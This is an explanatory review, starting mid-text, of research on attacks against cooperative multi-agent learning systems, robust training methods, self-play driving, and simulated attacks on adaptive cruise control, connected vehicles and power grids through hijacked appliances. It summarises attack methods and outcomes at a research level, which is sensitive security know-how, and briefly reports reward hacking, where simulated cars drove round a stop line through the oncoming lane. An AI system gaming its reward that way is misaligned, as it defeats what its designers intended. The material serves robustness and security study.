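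In 17 of 18 tasks, with teams of 50 to 400 agents, the method found a more damaging group than any of the five other selection methods tested, including random choice. In a simulated battle with 144 agents on the team, the team scored 250 when the 36 hostile agents were chosen at random and 86 when the method chose them. The choice mattered less with fewer attackers in a smaller team. With 8 hostile agents out of 64, the scores were 298 and 282, a difference well within the variation between runs.

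According to the method's estimates, the most damaging agents in the battle were those nearest the enemy. In a taxi simulation, they were the taxis near the centre, where most customers were. Picking the agents with the most neighbours, a natural choice from a network perspective, was only slightly better than picking at random.

Li, Mao and colleagues list voltage control and traffic control as uses for such large teams. Their experiments cover only the battle, the taxis and a model of flocking, so the scores cannot be converted into lost voltage margin or longer queues.

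### Attackers who know very little

*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) studies attackers who can slightly alter the agents' observations but know nothing about the agents' policies, actions or rewards. It does not examine how an attacker would gain access to the observations.

In the first attack, the attacker can read the agents' observations as well as change them. It learns to predict what each agent sees from what the others see, then makes small changes that make those predictions wrong. The agents then disagree about where things are, so they fail to coordinate. In the second attack, the attacker can't read the observations and adds a pattern that shifts each agent's observations in a different direction.

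Andam and colleagues tested both attacks on 22 tasks involving food gathering, warehouse robots and StarCraft. The first attack needed as few as 1,000 steps of recorded observations, and in two StarCraft tasks it was nearly as effective as an attack with full knowledge of the policies. The second generally did more damage than random noise in the gathering and warehouse tasks, but hardly more in several StarCraft tasks.

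The attacks often delayed the team without stopping it. In ten gathering tasks, the largest changes to observations increased the time taken by 12 to 286 per cent. The smallest changes had effects ranging from a 6 per cent decrease to a 34 per cent increase.

These attacks normally alter every agent's observations, though the first one remained strong when it reached at least half the agents. The closest real equivalent is a correlated failure, such as false satellite positioning signals across a whole area, rather than one hacked car.

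### Random faults and worst cases

The advantage of an intelligent attack over random misbehaviour seems to depend on how long the misbehaviour lasts. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, a unit that acted at random all game did almost as much damage as one controlled by an attacker. Interference in the Wolfpack tests lasted only a few steps, so the choice of moment and target mattered much more. The standard team won 79 per cent of games under random interference, but only 39 per cent under the Wolfpack attack.

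A search for the worst case also does not measure how often that case would occur. If 8 of 64 agents broke down at random, the chance that they would be the most damaging group of 8 is one in 4.4 billion.

StarCraft probably exaggerates the harm a brief lapse would do on roads or power grids. In the game, an opponent exploits the lapse at once, and dead units don't come back. Roads and grids usually have some spare margin, so the same lapse might cause only a delay. But when that margin is gone, a few seconds can matter just as much as in the game.

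### Making dangerous traffic frequent

Engineers can use hostile agents to test an automated car before it meets real traffic. They usually want to know its crash rate in normal traffic, which *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines as

$$\mu=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\,[I(x)].$$

Here $x$ is one complete test drive, $p$ is the distribution of such drives in natural traffic, and $I(x)$ is 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't.

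Estimating the crash rate directly is slow because crashes are rare. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) simulated 400 m drives on a two-lane highway, and the car crashed about once in six million drives. Estimating this rate to within 30 per cent (at 90 per cent confidence) takes about 30 crashes, and therefore about 190 million drives.

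Making the surrounding drivers more dangerous produces crashes sooner but inflates the rate. Importance sampling corrects for this. The simulator draws drives from a more dangerous distribution $q$, and each crash counts as $p(x)/q(x)$ of a crash:

$$\mu=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[I(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right].$$

If a dangerous cut-in happens in one natural drive in 10,000 but one test drive in ten, a crash that follows it counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value equals the true rate under $p$, as long as $q$ gives a nonzero probability to every drive that could end in a crash.

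Finding a good $q$ is the hard part. Feng and colleagues train a neural network to control the surrounding cars. These drive naturally except at selected moments, when one of them makes a dangerous move with a learned probability. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at the simpler task of causing as many crashes as possible, because almost all of its data came from uneventful driving. Dense reinforcement learning discards the steps with no realistic chance of a crash and joins up the rest. This removed 99.3 per cent of the steps in the simpler task, and the network then learned to cause crashes.

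On the two-lane highway, the trained traffic raised the raw crash rate about 20,000-fold, to 3.2 per 1,000 drives. The weighted estimate agreed with the one from natural traffic and needed about 91,000 drives. At a simulated German roundabout, the number of drives needed fell from 8.9 million to 3,760.

Despite the mathematics, the estimate can still be wrong in practice. A variant that gathered its training data with the same policy it was learning underestimated the crash rate. The weights also depend on $p$, so if real drivers look at their phones more often than they do in the model of natural traffic, the estimate will be too low no matter how many drives the simulator runs.

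### Whether generated drivers behave like real ones

Newer generators are designed to make dangerous drivers look more human. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024) first imitates human driving, then uses reinforcement learning to make it more dangerous, and is 44 per cent more efficient than its baseline. *CrashAgent* (2025) uses language models that can also interpret images to turn the text and pictures in crash reports into simulations.

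*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares generated crashes with reconstructions of real ones. Real drivers mostly braked, and braked harder as the impact approached. In two earlier generators, the hostile car mostly kept accelerating into the car under test, as a malicious agent would. Most real crashes instead involve erratic drivers who notice the danger too late.

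Peng and colleagues' generator, CrashSim, looks up a real crash that resembles the current traffic scene and uses its timing and relative motion to guide the simulated vehicles. They used it to create more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes. Five driving planners differed more clearly in safety on these than on ordinary recorded scenes. A planner's failure rate on such a collection is useful for comparing it with other planners, but not for estimating how often it would crash in normal traffic, which is far less dangerous.

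CrashSim's mix of crash types is close to that in US crash records. Most of its impacts are at the front of the tested car, which Peng and colleagues treat as typical of crashes that the tested car causes. Such crashes suit a test of the planner. But in most of the serious Waymo crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, another vehicle had rear-ended the driverless car.

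## Training policies to withstand faulty or hostile teammates

The obvious way to stop a team from relying too heavily on each of its members is to include failures in training. Methods differ mainly in how severe the failures are, how often they happen, and whether the agents try to work out which of them have failed.

### Training against the worst case

In minimax training, the team maximises its reward while an adversary that controls some of its members minimises it:

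$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\sigma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t R_t\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the team's joint policy and $\sigma$ the adversary's. Unlike the attacks on frozen policies, both sides keep learning, so the team can adapt to each new attack.

M3DDPG, an early deep learning method from 2019, trains each agent to assume that its teammates will shift their actions slightly in whatever direction does the most harm. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* criticises this as too conservative, because an attacker is unlikely to control every teammate.

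Suppose a car is waiting to pull out at a junction where another automated car should give way, and the scores are the same as in the crate example. Waiting scores 0. If the other car fails to give way with probability $p$, pulling out scores $10-60p$ on average. When $p=0.01$, the average is 9.4, so the car should pull out. But training against an adversary that is always active makes $p$ equal to 1, so the car learns to wait at every junction.

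M3DDPG avoids this extreme by allowing only small changes to the teammates' actions, so the team never trains with a teammate that goes badly wrong. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that how well a team copes with a small disturbance to every agent is a poor guide to how well it copes with a large disturbance to one. They give this as the reason M3DDPG fails when a single agent is heavily disturbed.

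### Choosing when a teammate fails

Mguni and colleagues' method, MARTA, adds two learning agents during training. A Switcher watches the whole team and decides at each step whether a fault occurs and which agent has it. An Adversary then chooses the faulty agent's actions, which are either random or as harmful as possible. Neither is used after training, so the trained team runs about as fast as an ordinary one.

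Each fault costs the Switcher an amount $c$. It maximises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\,(R_t+c\,F_t)\right],$$

where $F_t$ is 1 if a fault occurs at step $t$ and 0 if not. A fault is therefore worthwhile only where it costs the team more than $c$.

Suppose a fault lowers the team's total reward by 10 at a junction and by 1 on an open road, even after the other cars have responded as well as they can. With $c=5$, the Switcher causes faults only at junctions, so the cars learn to check on one another there and can still rely on one another elsewhere. With $c$ below 1, faults occur everywhere and the cars again train against a constant worst case. With $c$ above 10, faults never occur and the team learns nothing about them. In Traffic Junction, a simple simulation of cars crossing a grid of roads, the Switcher concentrated its faults at intersections and at the points where cars entered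 or left.

The right value of $c$ isn't always obvious, so Mguni and colleagues also offer a version with a fixed budget of faults, in which the Switcher tracks how many it has left.

Their convergence proof takes the value of each state to be the smaller of two numbers:

$$v(s)=\min\Big\{c+\min_{i,\,a_i}\max_{a_{-i}}Q(s,a_i,a_{-i}),\;\;\max_{a}\big[R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,v(s')\big]\Big\}.$$

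The first is what the team can still get after the worst fault by any single agent $i$, plus $c$. The second is what the team gets with no fault at this step. The symbol $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all agents except $i$. Applying this formula to any two different guesses at $v$ brings them closer together by at least a fixed factor, so repeating it leads to the same answer from any starting point. A form of Q-learning reaches that answer with probability 1 if it stores a separate value for every state and action in a table.

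The method still converges when a linear function replaces the table, but not necessarily to the right answer. The error can be up to $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ times that of the best linear fit, which is about seven when $\gamma=0.99$. These results do not cover the neural networks used in the experiments. The formula also treats healthy agents as if they see the faulty action before responding, whereas real cars often have to act at the same moment.

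Mguni and colleagues added MARTA to QMIX and to VDN, a simpler method that adds up the agents' individual values. The table gives average scores from three training runs, and higher is better. The fault settings often differ between QMIX and VDN, so each method's scores are comparable only with those of its own MARTA version.

| Task | QMIX | QMIX with MARTA | VDN | VDN with MARTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
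| Traffic Junction | −54.2 | −48.2 | −40.1 | −24.9 |
| Food gathering | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Pursuit (SimpleTag) | 395 | 480 | 347 | 420 |
| StarCraft, 3 units | 1.14 | 2.45 | 2.57 | 5.57 |
| StarCraft, 8 units | 4.18 | 4.57 | 5.08 | 5.58 |
| StarCraft, 5 mixed units | 4.87 | 6.08 | 6.05 | 7.31 |

MARTA improved all 12 averages, which is unlikely to be chance, but some individual gains are uncertain. The largest percentage gain was for VDN in the three-unit battle, where the ordinary team's scores had a standard deviation of 3.14, more than their average. In Traffic Junction, QMIX learned more slowly at first with MARTA than without it.

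The timing of the faults seems to matter. The team did much worse when the Switcher was replaced with one that caused faults at random moments.

### Working out which teammate is faulty

An agent could be more selective still if it knew which teammate to distrust. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* gives every agent a hidden type $\theta_i$ at the start of each episode, 0 for cooperative and 1 for Byzantine. (A Bayesian game is one in which players act on beliefs about facts they can't see.) Each agent updates its belief about the types from its history $H_i$ of observations and actions, and the team looks for the policy that solves

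$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid H_i)}\Big[\min_{\sigma}V_\theta(s)\Big],$$

where $V_\theta(s)$ is the expected future reward if the types are $\theta$. The agent still expects a Byzantine teammate to do its worst, but it weighs that danger by how likely the teammate is to be Byzantine. Earlier methods used the prior $p(\theta)$ throughout and ignored what the teammates had done so far.

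At the junction, suppose the other car has a 25 per cent chance of being Byzantine. If the car knows only this, pulling out scores −5 on average, so it always waits and scores 0. Now suppose that a normal car slows down early 95 per cent of the time and a Byzantine one 10 per cent of the time. If the other car slows early, the chance that it is Byzantine drops to 3.4 per cent, and pulling out scores about 8 on average. If it doesn't, the chance rises to 86 per cent and the car waits. The average score over both cases is 5.9.

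A deployed agent can't apply Bayes' rule exactly because it doesn't know its teammates' policies. So during training, when the true types are known, a neural network learns to estimate them from the history.

The researchers tested the method on a small matrix game, a food-gathering task and a StarCraft battle of four units against three. A trained attacker controlled one agent for the whole episode. The team's scores stayed close to the maximum possible under attack and matched those of a team that knew the true types. Without an attack, the team did about as well as an ordinary one. A version that used only the prior spread its fire over two enemies. In one battle, two of its damaged units treated the attacker's advance as help and fell back, which left a weaker teammate exposed.

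The paper proves that acting on updated beliefs is at least as good as acting on the prior, but only as time goes to infinity, and cars at a junction have only a few seconds. A hostile car can also learn that slowing early wins trust. If it slows early 95 per cent of the time, as a normal car does, slowing early doesn't help tell the two apart, and the belief stays at 25 per cent. Hu's simulated pedestrian learned a similar tactic.

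Mguni and colleagues compared this Bayesian method with MARTA in four environments. The two did about equally well when the same agent was always faulty, but MARTA did better in all four when any agent could fail at any step. MARTA's advantage may have as much to do with the methods' assumptions as with their training. The Bayesian method assumes that an agent's type never changes during an episode, so it can infer little from a brief fault that moves from one agent to another.

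### Policies that don't overreact

A small sensor error can have a large effect if it tips a policy from one action to another. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, penalise such jumps during training. Their method, ERNIE, adds to the usual training loss a multiple of

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}D\big(\pi(o+\delta),\,\pi(o)\big),$$

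where $o$ is what the agent observes, $\delta$ an error of size at most $\epsilon$, and $D$ the resulting change in the policy's output. The adversary here attacks only the observation, and the training rewards policies that it can't move far.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that if the action probabilities change by at most $L$ per unit of error, errors of up to $\epsilon$ change the expected total reward by at most $2L\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. The bound is loose. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the total rewards of any two policies differ by at most 200, so the bound is informative only when $L\epsilon$ is below 0.01.

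A second penalty, applied to the critic, is meant to guard against hostile teammates. It measures how much the critic's estimate for the whole team changes when a few agents' actions change in the worst way. Changing one agent's action at a time was enough in the experiments.

They trained four simulated traffic lights, in a two-by-two grid, to minimise total travel time. They then changed the cars' speeds, the amount of traffic or the road layout, or added noise to the observations. The ordinary team did badly after even small changes, while ERNIE's results held up better. Training with random noise helped against noise but not against changed car speeds. In another test, an attacker altered the action of a randomly chosen light 3 or 5 per cent of the time. The version with the second penalty again kept a higher reward than the ordinary team or the one trained with noise. However, this attack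 is much milder than taking over one junction for a whole day, and a four-junction network is far smaller than a city's.

Smoothness is also a drawback where a small difference should change the action, such as whether a pedestrian is standing on the kerb or has just stepped off it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that real environments are not always smooth and suggest adapting the strength of the penalty to the situation.

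### Attackers who lie low

In a simulator, the designer decides which faults occur. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies what a team can learn when some of its members are already compromised. A central policy announces a joint plan, and the compromised members see it and may replace their own actions. These members stay the same throughout, but the team doesn't know who they are. It observes the rewards and the resulting states, but not the action each member took. The team aims to learn a policy that maximizes its worst-case reward.

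Suppose a team can choose plan A or plan B, and each earns 1 if nobody interferes. One plan is safe, but an attacker can reduce the other's reward to 0. If the attacker never interferes, every episode earns 1, so the records are the same whichever plan is safe. Any rule for choosing a plan from these records will therefore pick the vulnerable plan at least half the time in one of the two cases. Sun and Wang use this kind of argument to prove that no algorithm can guarantee security from such records alone, however many episodes it sees. A fleet with a clean operating record may therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker that hasn't yet acted.

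They also prove that a policy's shortfall in worst-case reward has two parts. One is a learning error, which their algorithm reduces towards zero per episode. The other is the gap between what the attacker did and the worst it could have done, which the team can't see. If the attacker always does its worst, this gap is zero and the team eventually learns a secure policy.

For a problem with two agents, two actions per agent, ten states and ten steps per episode, the algorithm's published bound improves on a trivial one only after more than 80 billion episodes. The algorithm also relies on an optimisation step that nobody has shown how to carry out efficiently, and there are no experiments. The impossibility result is more useful in practice because it applies to any method that learns only from such records.

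### A large comparison of training choices

Li and colleagues ran 82,620 experiments on three standard methods, MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO. The total comes from 18 tasks, 34 training set-ups, five random seeds and 27 tests of each trained team. Three tasks involve traffic control and three involve voltage control on a power grid, in simulators built from real data. The rest involve robot hands and small drones.

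The researchers used 13 kinds of disturbance. Six affected observations, six affected actions and one changed physical properties such as mass. To measure robustness, the researchers scored each team during the disturbance. To measure resilience, they started a new episode without the disturbance, from the state in which it had left the team. The third test had no disturbance at any point.

Teams that did well in normal conditions also tended to cope with mild disturbances, but this link weakened as disturbances became more severe. Robustness to one kind of disturbance (to observations, to actions or through physical changes) did not carry over to the others, nor did it carry over between disturbances to one agent and disturbances to all of them.

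Training settings had a stronger effect than the choice of method in nine of the 18 tasks. The table lists the main settings, with the researchers' explanations.

| Training choice | Usual effect | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the best version of the team, not the last | Better | Robustness keeps changing after normal performance levels off |
| Faster learning for the critic than for the policies | Better | The critic keeps up as the policies change |
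| Leaky ReLU in place of ReLU, two functions inside a neural network | Better | ReLU can leave units inactive until a disturbance suddenly activates them |
| More exploration with MAPPO and HAPPO | Better | The team sees more states in training |
| One shared network for all agents | Worse | Agents in different positions need different policies |
| GAE and PopArt, common aids to stable learning | Worse | GAE can amplify errors when rewards are rare and variable |

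Sharing one network helped when the agents were all alike, but it also gives every agent the same weaknesses, which makes them more likely to fail together.

With the best settings for each task, robustness rose by 35 per cent on average, resilience by 60 per cent and normal performance by 53 per cent. The same settings also improved teams trained with ERNIE. These gains are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the settings by their scores on the same measures. The "best version" is also chosen by a combined score that includes the disturbances, so a designer has to know which disturbances to test. When the tests disturbed a single agent's actions, the disturbance had only a 20 per cent weight in that agent's policy, so an agent under an attacker's full control would be a harder test.

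### Varied drivers in place of an adversary

Most dangerous drivers are careless rather than malicious. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) at Apple trained a driving policy through self-play, in which it learns by interacting with copies of itself. They designed no adversary and used no human driving data. The policy drove 1.6 billion km in their simulator, Gigaflow, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

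One neural network controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. The agents behave differently because each has its own random reward weights for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, obeying traffic lights and so on. Some drive cautiously, others are likely to run red lights, and a rare few will drive against the traffic. The policy receives the weights of the agent it is controlling but not those of the others, so it has to cope with drivers it can't predict.

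Training with many types of driver improves the average result across them, so a rare type influences the policy only in proportion to how often it appears. Minimax training instead improves the worst result. A driver who doesn't mind crashing is also different from one who is trying to crash.

The policy beat the best specialised policies on three driving benchmarks without further training. On one, Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios. The researchers reviewed them all and judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. On another, nuPlan, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, and they attributed two to other vehicles running red lights. A more defensive policy might still have avoided some of the crashes that other vehicles caused.

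In simulated traffic, the policy drove an average of 3 million km between incidents, equal to 17.5 years of continuous driving, but the other drivers were copies of the same policy.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu in Estonia, with networks about a tenth of the size. Their policies scored about 30 on a benchmark where Gigaflow's scored 93. Some failures were due to reward hacking, in which a policy earns its reward in a way the designers didn't intend. The simulator penalised cars for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only their own lane, so some cars drove round it through the oncoming lane.

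Their training records also show that one careless driver makes a collision much more likely. Each driver had a random weight between 0 and 1 on avoiding collisions. By chance, about 19 per cent of pairs would include a driver with a weight below 0.1, but such pairs accounted for 49 per cent of collisions. They were thus about four times as likely to collide as other pairs. The other driver's weight made little difference, which Sisask and colleagues suggest is because both drivers must act to avoid a collision.

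### Conventions that people don't share

Self-play can also produce drivers that cope well with one another but not with people. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of cases, and hiding the line changed the outcome only once. The cars had settled on a convention of their own. A human driver on the main road would expect to go first, so a car that relied on this convention could pull out in front of them.

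Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, address this with a small amount of recorded driving. They first train a policy $\tau$ to imitate people, then penalise the self-play policy $\pi$ for straying from it:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{self-play}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)\big],$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two policies' action probabilities differ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

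Training with thirty minutes of human driving data reduced the share of runs in which the car caused a collision from 2.1 to 0.7 per cent when it was tested among recorded human drivers. However, the share in which it left the road rose from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent, so about 97 per cent of runs were fully successful both before and after. The recorded drivers follow their original paths whatever the car does, so the test measures whether the car fits in with them but not how they would react to it.

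Imitating ordinary drivers should help a car among ordinary drivers. Nothing in this experiment tests whether it helps or hurts when someone drives erratically.

### Normal performance, new faults and field tests

Robust training has barely reduced normal performance in simulation. Teams trained with the Bayesian method matched ordinary teams when nobody was attacking, and StarCraft teams trained under Wolfpack attacks did slightly better than ordinary teams in normal games. But ordinary teams nearly always win these games, so a small loss of skill would be hard to detect. MARTA's scores in the table all come from tests with faults, so they don't measure its effect on normal performance. On a road, caution also reduces capacity because it means longer gaps between cars.

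Coping with faults that were absent from training is harder. In Traffic Junction, MARTA did worse when the faults in the test differed from those in training. The evidence conflicts on whether training against bad actions also protects teams against altered observations. It did in tests of the Bayesian method, but Li and colleagues found that it generally does not, and they cite the Bayesian method as an example. The results may differ because the earlier tests altered only one agent's observations. To its teammates, a misled agent looks like any other agent that acts badly, which they had trained for. If every agent's observations are wrong, each one also misjudges its own situation.

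None of these experiments had a trained team control real traffic lights, cars or inverters. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* lists traffic lights and power grids as future work. One obstacle for self-play driving is that the simulated drivers rely on exact information about their surroundings that on-board sensors can hardly supply (*Pictura*, 2026). *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains drivers from simulated camera-like images instead. Another obstacle is the range of road users. *SHRED* (2026) notes that Gigaflow's pedestrians and cyclists move according to the same equations as its cars, and gives each type its own equations.

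Sisask and colleagues intend to test their policy on the streets of Tartu, but still consider its collision rate too high. In 15 per cent of their simulated tests, the car drove over the crossing in front of a pedestrian who was already on it.

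## Simulated attacks on road traffic and power grids

Simulations of real roads and grids can measure the harm from an attack in minutes of delay or megawatts of lost supply, though their results depend heavily on which safeguards the modeller includes.

### Cars that brake for no reason

Gunter, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Compromised ACC vehicles can degrade current mixed-autonomy traffic performance while remaining stealthy*, consider an attacker who tampers with adaptive cruise control (ACC) software in the supply chain. At random moments, the altered software makes a car brake for a few seconds, then lets it drive normally again. The attack is designed not to cause crashes, so the car still brakes harder if the ACC system commands it. The attacker doesn't need to know how the ACC system is tuned.

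The simulations covered one direction of a 3 km stretch of US interstate, with four to five lanes and ramps, for 100 minutes at a time. Cars with adaptive cruise control made up 20 per cent of the traffic. The attacker controlled between 5 and 20 per cent of those cars, or 1 to 4 per cent of all vehicles.

In light and moderate congestion, only the strongest of the three versions of the attack did much harm. It could slow a car by 36 km/h in ten seconds, and in moderate congestion it cut the mean speed of traffic by over 7 per cent. The number of vehicles getting through barely changed. In heavy congestion, all three versions reduced the number getting through, by up to 3 per cent or almost 300 vehicles an hour. Their effect on mean speed was unclear, possibly because dense traffic is already full of braking waves and a few more make little difference.

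The worst attack in moderate congestion cost 307 dollars per kilometre of road per hour, equivalent to about 22 hours of driving time valued at 14 dollars per hour. That is tolerable on 3 km of road, but tampered software could be active on many roads at once.

Gunter and colleagues also built a detector for compromised cars. They trained a neural network to reproduce the speed records of normal cars, and treated any record it reproduced badly as suspicious. They assumed that every compromised car carried a phone reporting its position. Even so, the detector caught fewer than 3 per cent of compromised cars in eight of the nine combinations of attack and congestion, and 11 per cent in the ninth. With the strongest attack in moderate congestion, it flagged 2.4 per cent of compromised cars and 2 per cent of innocent ones. If 4 per cent of traffic is compromised, only about one in 20 flagged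 cars is compromised, which is hardly better than the one in 25 expected from picking cars at random.

When a simulated attack made a car brake to a complete stop, the detector reacted, but it also flagged the cars stuck behind. The car that had braked was at the front of the flagged group when the detector had data from every car, but with data from only half the cars, there was no way to tell whether the group included it.

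Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation leaves out the people in the compromised cars. Tesla owners complained about phantom braking, so complaints might reveal an attack that a detector misses. Annoyed drivers would also switch ACC off. A car without a driver would have neither safeguard.

### Slower traffic or crashes

An attacker can also make a car follow too closely. Wang and colleagues simulated 40 cars on a 1.4 km ring. Eight had ACC, and the attacker controlled four of those. The attack, described earlier with their 2024 stability analysis, changes the time gap the car tries to keep. The normal gap was 2.5 s, on top of a fixed standstill distance.

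Lengthening the gap to 4.5 s reduced the road's capacity but made traffic smoother. A slightly shorter gap increased both capacity and the size of braking waves. At 0.5 s, the waves led to rear-end collisions. Making the car's sensors overstate the distance ahead had a similar effect to shortening the gap, while false readings of the speed difference hardly changed capacity.

*An Analytical Framework for Modeling and Synthesizing Malicious Attacks on ACC Vehicles* (Wang, 2024) looks for attacks on adaptive cruise control that do damage without making a car drive strangely. Its mathematical condition for a "stealthy" attack is that the car still reacts in the right direction to changes in distance and relative speed, but no more strongly than usual. In a simulated line of ten cars, 30 seconds of such an attack on the second car disturbed the cars behind it long afterwards and raised their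 fuel consumption. Attacks that broke the condition made the car stop for no reason or crash. The study does not test the stealthy attacks against a detector.

Both studies suggest that attacks that slow a car mostly cause delays, while attacks that speed it up cause crashes. Cars behind a slowing car have a chance to react, but the car in front of a speeding one can do little. However, the simulated drivers react instantly, unlike real drivers, who may not brake in time when a car ahead slows. The eight-vehicle crash on the Bay Bridge began with a car braking to a stop.

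### False messages in connected traffic

Cars that share data by radio can keep shorter gaps, but the radio link gives attackers another point of entry. In *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, Silwal, Gao and colleagues (2026) simulated nine connected cars in a single lane at up to 36 km/h. Each car receives the position and speed of the three cars ahead. For each of those three, it calculates how it should accelerate if that car were directly in front, then applies the lowest of the three accelerations.

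The attacks in the table were all on the fifth car. The delays are for the sixth car, which normally takes 75 seconds to reach the 600 m mark.

| Attack on the fifth car | Result |
|---|---|
| Cars ahead appear 80 m further away | Hits the fourth car after 53 s |
| Cars ahead disappear from its data | Hits the fourth car after 43 s |
| Cars ahead appear to travel at a tenth of their speed | 3.9 s delay |
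| Forced braking for 10 s | 11.4 s delay |

When Silwal and colleagues attacked three cars at once, there were two collisions, one of them within five seconds.

Choosing the lowest acceleration protects against some false reports. If a car further ahead falsely appears to be distant, the nearest car still limits the receiver's acceleration. But one false report of a car close ahead is enough to slow the receiver, because the rule uses whichever report gives the lowest acceleration. For this reason W-MSR, the filtering method described earlier, discards extreme values on both sides. The collisions required the attacker to corrupt the car's own sensors as well as the radio messages, because working radar would have detected the fourth car.

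*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger simulation of 1,870 vehicles, including 374 attackers and another 150 vehicles that could change speed in response to messages. The attackers used 76 kinds of misbehaviour in nine groups, including sending false positions, repeating old messages and inventing vehicles that did not exist. Each group of misbehaviour led to some speed commands based on false messages.

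In one recorded sequence, a car changed speed because of a false message and then accurately broadcast its new movement, which made another car react. Because the second message was accurate, no check on its sender or content would have found anything wrong. The simulation probably exaggerates the danger, since it switched off the simulator's normal safe-speed check whenever a car was acting on a message. It also made a fifth of all vehicles attackers, which is a very large number.

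A much smaller intrusion may be enough to disrupt a platoon. According to *Resource-Aware Stealthy Attacks in Vehicle Platoons* (2025), compromising a single communication channel might destabilise the whole line. This fits the earlier result for platoons whose cars communicate only with their immediate neighbours.

### Better detection

Recent detectors use more information than a record of speeds. *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) adds a detector to the ACC system. It argues that the usual method of estimating what a sensor should read is not enough when an attacker adapts or shifts the readings gradually. A learned detector can look for unusual combinations of signals over time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) works on messages between vehicles and uses VeReMi,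 a public collection of simulated messages labelled as true or false.

A detector's high score on recorded messages doesn't show how much harm it prevents. Gaber and colleagues note that in such recordings the receiver's decisions never change the traffic that follows. A detector might catch most false messages but miss the few that cause a crash, or raise its alarm after the car has braked.

Another approach is to give receivers more information to check. In *Mitigating Degradation Attacks in Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Intention Sharing* (2026), cars share what they intend to do as well as their current state. The paper concludes that sharing only the current state can be insufficient when some participants are hostile.

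### Hijacked appliances

Switching on many appliances at once affects a power grid's frequency in much the same way as losing a power station. *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) studies what an attacker could do with a botnet, a large group of hacked devices under one person's control. The devices are internet-connected air conditioners, which use about 1 kW each, and water heaters, which use about 5 kW each. For comparison, the Mirai botnet had taken over about 600,000 devices, such as cameras and routers.

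The frequency simulation used a standard test grid with nine nodes and 315 MW of demand. A sudden rise in demand of about 30 per cent pushed the frequency below the generators' limit of 58.2 Hz (the normal value in North America is 60 Hz). Every generator disconnected, and the grid shut down in under ten seconds. Switching on 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 water heaters at once would cause such a rise.

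Studying line overloads requires a larger model, so Soltan and colleagues used data on the Polish transmission grid at its summer peaks in 2004 and 2008. When a line overloads and disconnects, its power shifts to other lines, which may overload in turn. In the 2008 model, a 1 per cent rise in demand, equivalent to switching on 210,000 air conditioners, disconnected 263 lines and cut off 86 per cent of demand. In the 2004 model, the same percentage rise disconnected one line and nobody lost power. More lines were close to their limits in 2008, which may explain much of the difference.

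The attack that needed the fewest devices used about 80,000 to randomly raise demand in some places and lower it in others, leaving total demand almost unchanged. It cut off 85 per cent of demand in the 2008 model, but changes ten times as large caused no outage in the 2004 model.

### The same attack with more protection

Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, repeated the experiment with a detailed model of the grid's protection. Their main model represented a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 nodes and about 82 GW of demand. The grid's operator asked them not to name it.

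The most important addition was automatic load shedding. The model disconnects 5 per cent of demand when the frequency falls to 59.3 Hz, and raises the total to 15 per cent at 58.9 Hz and 25 per cent at 58.3 Hz. On the nine-node grid, a 15 per cent rise in demand caused a complete blackout without load shedding. With it, the grid lost 15 per cent of its demand but kept all its generators and lines.

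The table compares the two studies. Device numbers assume 1 kW air conditioners.

| Study and grid | Change in demand | Devices | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soltan and colleagues, nine nodes | +30% | 90,000 | All generators disconnect |
| Soltan and colleagues, Poland 2008 | +1% | 210,000 | 86% of demand lost |
| Soltan and colleagues, Poland 2004 | +10% | 1.8 million | 46% of demand lost |
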